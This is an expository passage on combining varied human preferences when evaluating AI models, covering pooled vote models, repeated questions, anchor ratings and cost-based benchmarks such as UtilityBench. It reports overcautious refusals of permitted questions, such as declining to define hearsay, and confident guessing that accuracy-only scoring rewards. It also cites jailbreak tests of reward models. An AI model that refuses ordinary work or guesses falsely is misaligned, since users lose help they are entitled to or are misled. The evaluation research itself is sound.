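Such shifts don't affect the comparison of totals, since B stays ahead by 2. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves under weak conditions that a weighted sum is the only way of combining people's utilities that gives the same ranking for every set of utilities consistent with the votes. This is a good argument for averaging when votes are all an evaluator has. A company that knows from other sources how badly off each person would be can still put the worst-off first.

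Votes also leave the scale of utility undetermined. If A wins 71% of the patient's votes, the utility gap may be 0.9 with noise of standard size, or 0.09 with noise a tenth as large. Similarly, Fang and colleagues prove that in their normal model, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. The scale is only a choice of units for one rater, but comparing several raters requires deciding how their scales relate.

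### Two populations with the same votes

Suppose A is better by 2 units for 60% of raters, and B is better by 4 units for the other 40%. The majority picks A 88.1% of the time and the minority 1.8%, so A's share of the vote is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 53.6%.

A pooled model, which fits one set of scores to everyone's votes, puts A ahead by ln(0.536/0.464) = 0.14. But A's mean utility is 0.4 lower than B's, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

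The error arises because the logistic curve flattens. When a preference doubles from 2 units to 4, the vote share rises only from 88% to 98%, so votes barely reflect the minority's stronger feeling. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) make the general point that single votes reveal the average of σ(βL), where L is a person's utility gap and β measures how consistently people choose, while the target is the average of L. These two averages can favour different answers.

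In a population where A is better by 0.14 for everyone, A also wins 53.6% of the votes. An evaluator who sees the votes without any record of who cast them can't tell this population from the mixed one, no matter how many votes come in.

The claim that B is better on average also assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both groups, which votes cannot test. The minority's gap of 4 units is measured in multiples of that group's own noise. If these raters read more carefully and their noise is half the majority's, their gap is 2 on the majority's scale, and A is better on average by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. An evaluator therefore needs this assumption to say that the pooled model got the ranking wrong.

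### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the mixed population, the pooled model has no data on which group cast each vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the model that learns from it. Examples include the rater's identity, the criterion they applied and their mood.

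Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled Bradley–Terry learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The result assumes unlimited votes, with every pair compared equally often. It holds because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The predicted number for an answer with score x is the sum of σ(x − u) over all the scores u. This sum rises with x, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

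A Borda count takes the share of alternatives that an answer beats for each person, then averages these shares across people. It therefore gives extreme utilities less influence than a mean would. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. If these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10, mentioning it raises mean utility by 1.2. But most users vote against it, so a model trained on the votes will stop mentioning it.

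Muting strong preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a system catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But raters can still gain influence over a Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

The Borda order's dependence on the other answers in the comparison is harder to defend. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater, who assign three answers utilities of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second answer has the highest mean, 5. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on votes without first fitting a separate score, and which also follows the Borda order. If the third answer makes up 2% of the answers that raters see, and the other two share the rest equally, the method ranks the second answer above the first. At 4%, with the same preferences,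 it ranks the first above the second.

With enough votes, an evaluator could notice that a Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit this case. Raters choose the second answer over the first 50.2% of the time and the first over the third 57.5% of the time. A model fitted to those two results predicts that the second beats the third 57.7% of the time, but the true figure is 52.0%.

But a good fit doesn't prove that raters agree. In another example, three equally common types of rater assign a short, a medium and a long summary utilities of (0, 1, 4), (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, and the short and long ones tie. A single set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces these vote shares exactly and ranks the medium summary first, although its mean utility is 1 and each of the others has a mean of 1.33.

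These examples use invented utilities, but Shirali and colleagues found similar reversals in survey data. They estimated utilities from 5,101 people's answers about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The Borda count ranked first an option that was each political group's second or third choice, while the mean favoured another. A modest change in how often each option appeared also changed the Borda winner. The estimates rest on an assumed choice model, so they show that realistic opinions can produce the problem, but not how common it is.

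Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a ranking learned from pooled choices matches the ranking by mean utility if each answer's utility varies between people in the same way and independently of the other answers. This condition fails when utility varies widely between people for one answer but not for another, as with advice that matters greatly to a few people.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be when utilities run from 0 to 1. They measure the ratio of the highest available average utility to the average utility of the answer a method selects, using the worst population for that method. If each rater votes once, no method can guarantee a ratio below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). At β = 4, a rater facing the widest possible utility gap picks the better answer 98% of the time. The bound is then about 2.1, so the selected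 answer may be worth less than half as much on average as the best one.

The bound rises as raters become more consistent because a perfectly consistent rater votes the same way whether a preference is slight or overwhelming. Some noise helps the evaluator, since occasional lapses indicate that a preference is weak. The bound is a worst case, and most populations should lose less.

### When the hidden fact is the criterion

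The criterion behind a vote can be hidden context even if all raters share the same values. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They trained scoring models on each half and on both together, without telling the model trained on both which criterion applied. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a system into a harmful reply.

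The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. The figure was 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness, but that model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer to an ordinary question. The combined model scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that estimate a distribution of utilities for each answer. In one version, scoring answers by the 1% quantile, a very low point of the distribution, reduced the rate of preferring the harmful reply to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scored in the ordinary way, the same model preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard combined model, so the reduction came from the cautious scoring rule.

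This dataset allows a simpler remedy. Its labels record which criterion each rater used, so a developer can fit separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness and then decide openly how to combine them. The distributional method is useful when that record is missing.

### Asking twice and allowing abstentions

If votes stay anonymous and each rater chooses once, a better algorithm can't recover the missing information. Evaluators have to collect other data, such as a second answer from each rater on the same pair. In the mixed population, a rater's two answers match about 86% of the time because most raters have a firm preference. In the uniform population, they match only 50% of the time because everyone is close to indifferent.

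Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what can be learned from each kind of question. Let m be a rater's probability of choosing A minus their probability of choosing B. Across raters, m has mean μ and variance τ, and τ measures lasting disagreement between people. A third quantity, α, is the share of responses that would be a tie, a refusal or "I can't compare these" if the form allowed those answers. When the form forces a choice, they assume that each of these responses is equally likely to be A or B.

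The theorem is that anonymous forced votes determine μ and only limit the other two quantities. A's vote share is (1 + μ)/2, while α can be anything up to 1 − |μ|, and τ anything up to 1 − α − μ². In the mixed example μ is 0.07, so with no abstentions τ could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.995. Here are three populations that produce the same votes:

| Population | Votes for A | Same answer twice | Would abstain | τ |
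|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better by 2 for 60%, B by 4 for 40% | 53.6% | 86% | 0% | 0.71 |
| A is better by 0.14 for everyone | 53.6% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 7% always choose A, 93% have no preference | 53.6% | 54% | 93% | 0.07 |

A company might respond to the first population by offering both answers, to the second by picking either one, and to the third by asking what information the raters lacked. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses only anonymous votes to decide between two such populations will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

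An evaluator can learn τ by repeating questions. Two different raters from the mixed population disagree 49.7% of the time, and one rater asked twice gives different answers 14.0% of the time. The difference, 35.7 percentage points, is exactly half of τ. Giving raters an option to abstain reveals α directly. The evaluator needs both repeated questions and questions with an option to abstain to learn all three quantities.

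Asking a rater the same question twice gives an accurate τ only if the two answers are independent given the rater's preference. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it to be consistent will look more decided than they are, which inflates τ. Even an accurate τ doesn't explain why raters disagree, since raters who read the instructions differently produce the same τ as raters with different values. A single "no choice" button also combines indifference with the incomparability that Aumann allowed for, so separating them takes two buttons.

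The guarantees also require a lot of data. Suppose an evaluator wants to be 95% sure of sorting one pair of answers correctly, and both τ and α are at least 0.2 away from the chosen cut-offs. By the formulas that Saravanan and colleagues derive, about 15,300 single votes, 3,800 repeated pairs and 240 responses with an option to abstain are sufficient, though not necessary. In simulations, the full combination sorted the cases reliably with 512 single votes per question and at most 64 of each of the other responses. The paper has no data from real raters.

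### From repeats to mean utility

Asking twice shows that the mixed population is divided, but not which answer has the higher mean. To determine that, evaluators need to know how strongly each rater feels, and Aiyer and Shao ask how many repeats are needed to learn this.

A rater who picks A with probability p has a utility gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), in units where β is 1. This gap equals an infinite sum whose kth term is (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k. If the rater picks A on W of n occasions, H_W − H_(n−W) is an unbiased estimate of the sum of the first n terms, where H_k stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ is 0. The estimate omits the remaining terms, which are largest for raters with strong preferences.

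In the mixed population, this estimator puts A ahead by 0.07 on average with one question per rater and by 0.12 with three. The lead then shrinks, but B moves ahead only at twelve questions per rater, so an evaluator who asked a million raters eleven questions each would still rank the wrong answer first.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats has to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in mean utility between any two systems, and that good estimators need no more than this. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats. A more obvious method estimates each rater's gap by maximum likelihood, caps its size at the largest possible gap, and averages the results. This method needs the number of repeats to grow like 1/Δ², because for raters with the strongest preferences, capping removes the overestimates and keeps the underestimates. Of their methods,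 the one that needs the fewest answers picks the number of repeats for each rater at random, so that a few raters answer many times and most answer only a few.

All this requires independent repeats and a known β that is the same for everyone, which again assumes that the raters' units are comparable. Current practice is far from this. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where the public votes on AI answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Repeats would also probably not be independent, since a patient asked the same question about two medicines twelve times might just repeat the first answer.

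Some methods use different questions instead of repeating the same one. Fan and colleagues estimate a score for each user-item pair by pooling information across users. This works if a few underlying features account for most of the differences between items, and if the evaluator knows which votes came from the same user. Shirali and colleagues need only pairs of votes linked to the same rater, but they get an approximate correction to the pooled objective rather than the exact mean.

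They also examine a much richer case, in which every type of rater labels every pair. One direct training method converges on the best policy in this case, but it learns only from pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no method of this kind can use the rest. Fitting a separate scoring model for each type makes use of the remaining pairs but requires more training and storage.

### Response times

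People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so a rater's response time is another clue to its strength. In the mixed example, raters who choose B should decide faster than those who choose A.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that choices and response times together can recover the population's average preference even when raters are anonymous. The proof uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a rater decides once accumulated noisy evidence reaches a boundary. The boundary must be the same for everyone but can be unknown. *Time will tell* (2018) describes a related case in which each person chooses without error and takes longer when the utilities are close. In that case, if the combined data reveal a preference for one option, that option has higher total utility.

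A common boundary is a strong assumption, because a cautious rater who wants more evidence before answering will look like someone with a weak preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those of a single rater, and uses only their order. In simulations, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. It makes weaker assumptions about response times, but it generally requires knowing who each rater is, which the anonymous method was meant to avoid.

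### Choosing the best of three

Evaluators may also want to know whether people who like one answer tend to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that evaluators can't learn this from pairwise votes if utilities follow a joint normal distribution. For any set of three or more answers, infinitely many patterns of correlation predict the same votes on every pair.

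Suppose two thorough answers and one short answer have the same mean utility, and every pairwise vote splits 50–50. If each person's three utilities are independent and equally variable, each answer is best for a third of people. If instead each person values the two thorough answers almost equally, the short answer is best for half of people and each thorough answer for a quarter. The pairwise votes are the same in both cases. In the second case, an evaluator who assumed independence would expect two thirds of people to choose a thorough answer from the three, but only half would.

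Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that adding best-of-three choices to pairwise comparisons is enough to recover the means and all the correlations, once the analyst fixes an arbitrary zero and scale. The chance that a person ranks the answers in the order i, j, k equals the chance that j beats k minus the chance that j is the best of the three. In the correlated case, 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of people rank the short answer first and then the two thorough ones in a given order. If the utilities were independent, the share would be 1/6.

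The raters can stay anonymous, and nobody has to answer twice. But the result relies heavily on the assumption that utilities are jointly normal. Under that assumption, the answer that wins most votes in a pair always has the higher mean utility, so the conflict in the 60–40 population can't arise. That population has two separate clusters, which a normal model would describe badly. Three-way choices are therefore a good way to learn which preferences go together, but they don't replace repeated answers from the same rater when a population is split.

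### Anchor questions

When raters only compare answers, their choices don't reveal whether any answer is good. With anchor questions, raters judge one answer at a time, for example whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Fang and colleagues prove that if an answer's utility is normally distributed, two such thresholds determine its mean and standard deviation.

Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of raters who place the answer above thresholds t₁ and t₂. With z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), the standard deviation is s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and the mean is r = t₁ + s·z₁. Suppose "acceptable" is at 0 and "excellent" at 1. If 84% of raters call an answer acceptable and 50% call it excellent, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69% call another answer acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2. The two answers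 would tie in a vote, but 31% of raters find the second unacceptable, compared with 16% for the first.

A company with a gate needs those percentages, and no number of pairwise votes would supply them. However, "acceptable" has to mean the same thing to every rater. If the pharmacist has a stricter standard than the patient, the formulas treat the difference in standards as a difference in utility. Asking a more concrete question, such as whether the rater would take both tablets after reading the answer, may reduce the problem.

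Fang and colleagues report better predictions on four datasets in which raters or AI judges disagreed. They took their anchor labels from existing scoring models and AI judges, and set the thresholds at chosen quantiles of the scores. The proof doesn't depend on who supplies the labels, but the experiments don't show that human raters would use the thresholds consistently.

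## Benchmarks that assign prices, points or gates to outcomes

Evaluators can decide in advance what each outcome is worth instead of inferring utility from votes. They can put a price on a wrong answer, give points for each thing an answer gets right, or disqualify answers that fail a test. Somebody has to choose the numbers, and the choice depends on whose losses that person has in mind.

### A price for every outcome

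Zellinger and Thomson argue in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) that an organisation choosing a language model should reduce each model's performance to a single dollar figure. Buyers often have to choose between a cheap model that makes many mistakes and an expensive one that is accurate. Neither Pareto-dominates the other, so the buyer can't choose between them by ruling out dominated models.

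The organisation first states three prices:

- The price of error, λ_E, is the most it would pay to avoid one wrong answer.
- The price of latency, λ_T, is the most it would pay to get an answer one second sooner.
- The price of abstention, λ_A, is the most it would pay to avoid one query going unanswered.

The reward for a query is then

r = −(C + λ_T·T + λ_E·E + λ_A·A),

where C is the dollar cost of running the model and T is the waiting time in seconds. E is 1 if the model makes an error and 0 otherwise, and A does the same for abstentions. The best model has the highest average reward.

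This is a weighted sum whose weights are prices. An organisation can check a price against wages, refunds and other real costs, which it can't do with a weight of 0.4 on harm.

Suppose two models never abstain and waiting costs nothing. The first costs c₁ per query and has an error rate of e₁, while the second costs more, c₂, and has a lower error rate, e₂. Their average losses are c₁ + λ_E·e₁ and c₂ + λ_E·e₂, which are equal when

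λ_E = (c₂ − c₁)/(e₁ − e₂).

If a cheap model costs $0.002 per query and errs 30% of the time, and an expensive one costs $0.04 and errs 10% of the time, the break-even price of an error is $0.038/0.2 = $0.19. The expensive model is the better choice for a buyer who would lose more than that from a mistake.

The buyer therefore doesn't need an exact price for a mistake. A company that knows only that a mistake costs it between $1 and $1,000 can still tell which model to choose, because the expensive model is better over the whole range. Zellinger and Thomson recommend recalculating the best model at many prices and note that the winner often stays the same over a wide range.

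Latency can greatly change the result. If the expensive model takes 45 seconds longer and waiting costs $10 a minute, the delay adds $7.50 to each query and raises the break-even price to about $38. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that a hospital using a model to write medical notes might lose over $100 from an error but only $1 from a minute's delay. An online shop's search engine might lose $1 from an error, but even a tenth of a second's delay drives customers away. The hospital and the shop could reasonably rank the same models in opposite orders.

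Weighted sums can miss some undominated options. Zellinger and Thomson reply that a company can split its queries at random between two models and get a weighted average of their costs and error rates. If no set of prices selects a third model, some such split will usually do at least as well as that model. This works for a company that handles thousands of queries, but not for a patient who receives one answer.

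### What the prices implied in 2025

Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on 500 of the hardest questions in the mathematics benchmark MATH. Three were reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. These made far fewer errors than the other three but cost 10 to 100 times as much per query and took up to 10 times as long.

Zellinger and Thomson found that the reasoning models gave the better trade-off once a mistake cost more than a certain amount, but they report different figures for that threshold. With free waiting, it is $0.01 in their abstract and $0.20 in their results. With waiting priced at $10 a minute, it is $10 in the introduction and $100 in the results.

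The first discrepancy hardly matters, because a mistake that makes a worker redo a five-minute task costs $0.20 even at a wage of $2.40 an hour. The second matters more, because many business errors plausibly cost between $10 and $100. All four figures describe models available in mid-2025, at June 2025 prices, on problems the models may have seen in training.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organisations should usually buy the most powerful model available, because errors cost much more than computation. They also compared a large model alone with a cascade, in which a small model answers first and passes the query to the large model if it is unsure. When waiting was assigned no cost, the large model alone was usually better if an error cost more than $0.10.

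Llama 3.1 405B was the one exception. It did poorly by itself, but a cascade that started with it beat the large model in most scenarios, even when errors cost $10,000. It was unusually good at detecting its own mistakes. Suppose a small model passes 40% of queries to a large model, including most of the 30% it would get wrong, and answers only 5% of all queries wrongly itself. If the large model errs on 10% of the queries it receives, the cascade's error rate is 5% + 4% = 9%, lower than the large model's own 10%.

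A model's own cost and error rate therefore don't determine its value inside a larger system. The evidence for this case is a little weak, because Llama 3.1 405B also marked the answers. Zellinger and Thomson expect this to have little effect, since the model was given the correct answers.

### Whose loss is the price of error?

To show how an organisation might find its price of error, Zellinger and Thomson estimate one for medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits. The price is the average cost of a lawsuit multiplied by the chance that an error leads to one. They use four inputs:

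- A lawsuit costs $500,000 on average.
- Two thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error.
- One diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit.
- One diagnosis in 100 is wrong.

By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a lawsuit after an error is (2/3 × 1/100,000)/(1/100), or 1 in 1,500. Multiplying by $500,000 gives $333. Zellinger and Thomson state an estimate of about $1,000 before calculating it, and later use a range of $100 to $1,000.

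The error rate is the least certain input, loosely derived from a finding that 1 adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year. If 1 diagnosis in 20 were wrong, the price would fall to $67, and if 1 in 1,000 were wrong, it would rise to $3,333. Under this method, the price of an error falls as errors become more common, because the same number of lawsuits is spread over more errors. The price is also too high if many lawsuits end without a payment.

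The $333 is the doctor's expected liability. On these numbers, 1,499 of every 1,500 errors lead to no lawsuit and cost the doctor nothing, but a patient with a missed tumour suffers whether or not they sue. Leaving out the patient's loss is consistent with Zellinger and Thomson's definition of the user as the organisation that deploys the system. The result is one stakeholder's value function, and a hospital would be wrong to treat it as everyone's loss from an error.

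The difference affects when the system should abstain. Suppose that passing a query to a human doctor costs $50. If the hospital prices an error at $333, the system should abstain when its chance of error is above 15%. If an error costs the average patient the equivalent of $5,000, it should abstain above 1%. The system would therefore answer a query with a 5% chance of error under the hospital's price, but pass it to a doctor under the patient's.

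### Cost per correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a dollar score that doesn't require a price for errors. The score is the cost of one attempt at a problem divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, this is the expected cost of getting one correct answer.

For the two models above, the cost per correct answer is 0.002/0.7 = $0.003 and 0.04/0.9 = $0.044. The cheap model is better by a factor of more than 15 on this measure, although the expensive one scores higher under Zellinger and Thomson's reward whenever a mistake costs more than $0.19. Both scores are in dollars, but Erol and colleagues' ratio counts a wrong answer only as a wasted attempt. That suits a programmer who can discard failures using a reliable automatic test, but not a patient who acts on the first reply.

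Zellinger and Thomson also object to the assumption that attempts are independent. A model that is right on 70% of questions may give the same wrong answers to the other 30% on every attempt. This is a sound objection to dividing cost by a model's overall accuracy, but Erol and colleagues define the chance of success separately for each problem and estimate it from repeated attempts. Under their definition, the cost per correct answer is infinite for a problem the model never solves.

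To keep the average finite, the calculation includes a human expert, assumed to be nearly always right, and uses either the model or the expert on each problem, whichever is cheaper. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a correct answer then cost $2.03 on average with OpenAI's o3-mini and $14.01 with its GPT-4o. For adding two-digit numbers, the small Llama 3.1 8B was about 400 times cheaper than OpenAI's reasoning model o1. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the dependence of cost on the task applies more generally. The calculation also assumes that the organisation knows in advance which problems to give to the expert, which few organisations know.

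### Penalties for guessing

Many benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam in which a student loses nothing by guessing. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Developers who select for accuracy will therefore tend to choose models that state falsehoods confidently.

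*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got over three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

The classic remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, subtract L points for a wrong one and give 0 for an abstention. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, so it should answer only if p is at least L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 requires 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 requires 75% and a penalty of 9 requires 90%. Kalai and colleagues add that evaluators should state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, because a model can't adjust to a penalty it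 hasn't been given.

They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, this method cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer interested in accuracy would reject it. With the rubric stated, it improved the score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, however, they had the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain, so the improvement there is evidence for a different technique.

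Without the error-reduction method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt included the scoring rules. They would have scored higher by refusing every question.

Open rubrics remove the ambiguity from a test, but patients don't tell a chatbot that a wrong answer would harm them nine times as much as a right one would help. Outside a test, the system therefore has to judge the stakes from the question.

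### A separate price for each question

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give every question its own penalty. Their benchmark has 15,000 items. Half have verifiable answers and come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half call for a refusal, because the question lacks necessary information or rests on a false premise. Each response receives one of these utilities:

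| | The question has an answer | The question calls for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers | +1 if right, −L if wrong | −L |
| The model refuses | −C_R | +1 |

L is the cost of a wrong answer to that question. C_R is the cost of an unnecessary refusal, which sends the user to customer support or another system. C_R is the same for every question and defaults to 2.

If a question has an answer and the model is right with probability p, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average and refusing is worth −C_R. The model should therefore answer if

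p ≥ (L − C_R)/(1 + L).

With C_R = 2, a question with L = 10 requires 73% confidence and one with L = 50 requires 94%. If L is 2 or less, the threshold is zero or lower, so any guess is at least as good as a refusal. Lei and colleagues set the median cost at 2, so half of the costs in the benchmark are 2 or less. Setting C_R to 0 gives Kalai and colleagues' rule.

The rule assumes that the question has an answer. If the model assigns this a probability of only q, then answering is worth qp(1 + L) − L and refusing is worth 1 − q(1 + C_R). The condition for answering becomes p ≥ 1/q − (1 + C_R)/(1 + L). For L = 10, the required confidence rises from 73% at q = 1 to 84% at q = 0.9, and at q = 0.5 no level of confidence is enough.

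In UtilityBench, Lei and colleagues count a necessary request for clarification as a refusal, so both earn the same utility. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gives a reason to score them separately. When the researchers removed the detail that showed what a question referred to, five models asked for clarification in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest. The guesses were wrong more often than answers to the full questions, and the models hedged wrong guesses no more often than other wrong answers. A user who is asked "Which tablets do you mean?" can still get help in the next message, while one who is told "I cannot answer" may leave.

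### Scoring a model's confidence

Lei and colleagues combine the utilities into a score called UtilityAUC, which also depends on whether a model is most confident in its most useful responses. They rank a model's responses by confidence, keep the top k and replace the others with refusals. They then plot the average utility as k rises from zero to the total number of responses, and measure the area under the curve. Finally, they rescale this area so that 0 represents the worst possible set of responses and ranking, and 1 the best.

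For example, a model might answer two answerable questions, with costs of 2 and 10, and get the first right and the second wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, but its UtilityAUC is 0.69 if it is more confident in the right answer and 0.08 if it is more confident in the wrong one. A model that answers the first question correctly and refuses the second scores 0.92.

In their main comparison of 20 models, Lei and colleagues ranked all answers equally, ahead of all refusals, without using confidence figures. Those results therefore mostly reflect when each model answered and when it refused. On a sample of 3,000 items, ranking by the models' reported confidence raised UtilityAUC by about 0.03 to 0.07. The reported confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their decisions to answer or refuse didn't.

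### Where the costs come from

AI judges set the 15,000 costs. In each comparison, a judge saw four questions and picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most damage and the one where it would do the least, a method called best–worst scaling. Lei and colleagues constructed 18,750 such sets of four and gave each to at least two judges from different model families, with more judges when the first ones disagreed. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices and converted each fitted score η into a cost,

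L = 2·exp(η − median η).

The harm assigned to a wrong answer ranges from 0.07 to 105 times the benefit of a right one, with a mean of 5.1 and a median of 2. The median is a convention taken from studies of monetary gambles, in which people often weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Those studies don't show that the median harm from a wrong answer is twice the benefit of a right one.

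A deeper problem with the exponential formula is that it relies on the scale of the fitted scores, which the judges' choices don't determine. Suppose an error on some question has a penalty of 10, five times the median. If the judges had ordered the questions the same way but with half as much noise, every gap in η would double. The penalty would then be 25 times the median, or 50, and the required confidence would rise from 73% to 94% even though the harm is the same.

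To compare the AI judges with people, Lei and colleagues asked 25 master's and doctoral students to make the same kind of choices for 1,500 items, with three students judging each set of four. The students' ranking of the costs had a correlation of 0.71 with the AI judges' ranking, where 1 would mean identical orders.

Part of this agreement could come from broad differences between datasets, such as those between medicine and trivia. To test this, Lei and colleagues shuffled the AI scores 9,999 times among items of the same source and type. No shuffle gave a correlation as high as 0.71, so the students and judges also agreed to some extent about individual questions. But the correlation compares only the order of the costs, so it can't confirm their ratios, which the answering rule depends on.

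All the AI judges imagined the same person, an "ordinary adult" who relies on a definite but wrong answer. This makes the comparisons consistent but leaves out people who would use the answer differently. For a question about a dose, the penalty for a wrong answer might be 50 for a patient who will take the tablets and 5 for a pharmacist who will check the figure first. With C_R = 2, a model should be 94% sure before answering the patient and 50% sure before answering the pharmacist. A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer the pharmacist and refuse the patient, but UtilityBench has only one penalty for the question.

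That penalty is also the same however wrong the answer is. A dose that is slightly too high loses as many points as one that is ten times too high.

### A bold model and a cautious one

GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 75.0% of the answerable questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash on only 61.7%. Gemini still had the higher UtilityAUC, 0.823 against 0.730. The rates that Lei and colleagues report are enough to work out how often each outcome occurred:

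| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question: right | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Answerable question: wrong | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Answerable question: refused | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Question calling for refusal: refused | 62.4% | 91.9% |
| Question calling for refusal: answered | 37.6% | 8.1% |

Sol rarely refuses a question that has an answer, but it also answers more than a third of the questions that don't. One of these was which of four drugs was the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands, with no diagnosis given. The penalty for an error was 14.6. Sol chose propranolol, and Gemini refused to answer. Gemini's caution also led it to refuse to define hearsay evidence or to answer a question whose answer was in the text supplied with it.

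Gemini's lead depends heavily on the mix of questions. As a rough check, we can assign every error the benchmark's mean cost of 5.1 and compare the models by average utility, without the confidence ranking. Sol then leads by about 0.19 per question on the answerable half, because it makes far fewer unnecessary refusals, and Gemini leads by about 1.80 per question on the other half. Gemini wins overall only if more than about 9% of questions call for a refusal. UtilityBench's share is 50%, which suits a stress test but is probably much higher than most companies would see. The true break-even share also depends on which questions each model gets wrong, but the mix clearly acts as a weight, even though no stakeholder was asked to set it.

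Lei and colleagues also recalculated the scores with C_R, the penalty for an unnecessary refusal, set between 0 and 64. The ranking of the 20 models barely changed between 0.5 and 4, shifted more noticeably at 8 and was substantially different at 16 and above. As the penalty rose, Sol moved up and the cautious Gemini 3.5 Flash moved down. A company with a well-staffed help desk and one with no help desk could therefore reasonably choose different models.

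The results support Lei and colleagues' main claim that accuracy is a poor guide to utility when some errors are worse than others. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 each answered 60% to 61% of answerable questions correctly, but their UtilityAUC scores were 0.757, 0.820 and 0.748. When Lei and colleagues let MiMo V2.5 reason before answering, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60% to 74%, but it also answered many more of the questions it should have refused, and its UtilityAUC fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

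UtilityAUC scores depend partly on the wording of the prompt. In the main comparison, every model had an instruction to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. Without this instruction, Qwen3.7 Plus's score fell from 0.768 to 0.663, a bigger change than the gap between Sol and Gemini. An instruction to first consider the consequences of an error barely improved its score over no instruction, but helped DeepSeek V4 Flash a great deal. A company can change a prompt much more easily than a model, so it should compare models using the prompt it intends to deploy.

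### Points and gates

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, uses more detailed scoring. Physicians assign points to specific criteria for each conversation, such as getting a fact right or telling the user when to seek urgent care. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, the points can be negative, so a criterion can describe something an answer should avoid. HealthBench can therefore penalise one dangerous error more than another on the same question, which UtilityBench doesn't do. The points reflect what physicians think a good answer contains, and patients might assign them differently.

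Adding up points is compensatory, meaning that points gained on one criterion can offset points lost on another. For example, a rubric for the question about two medicines might give 5 points for naming the interaction, 3 for listing warning signs, 2 for explaining when to take each tablet, and −6 for telling the patient to double up after a missed dose. An answer that does all four gets 4 points despite the dangerous advice, while a short answer that lists the warning signs and refers the patient to a pharmacist gets only 3.

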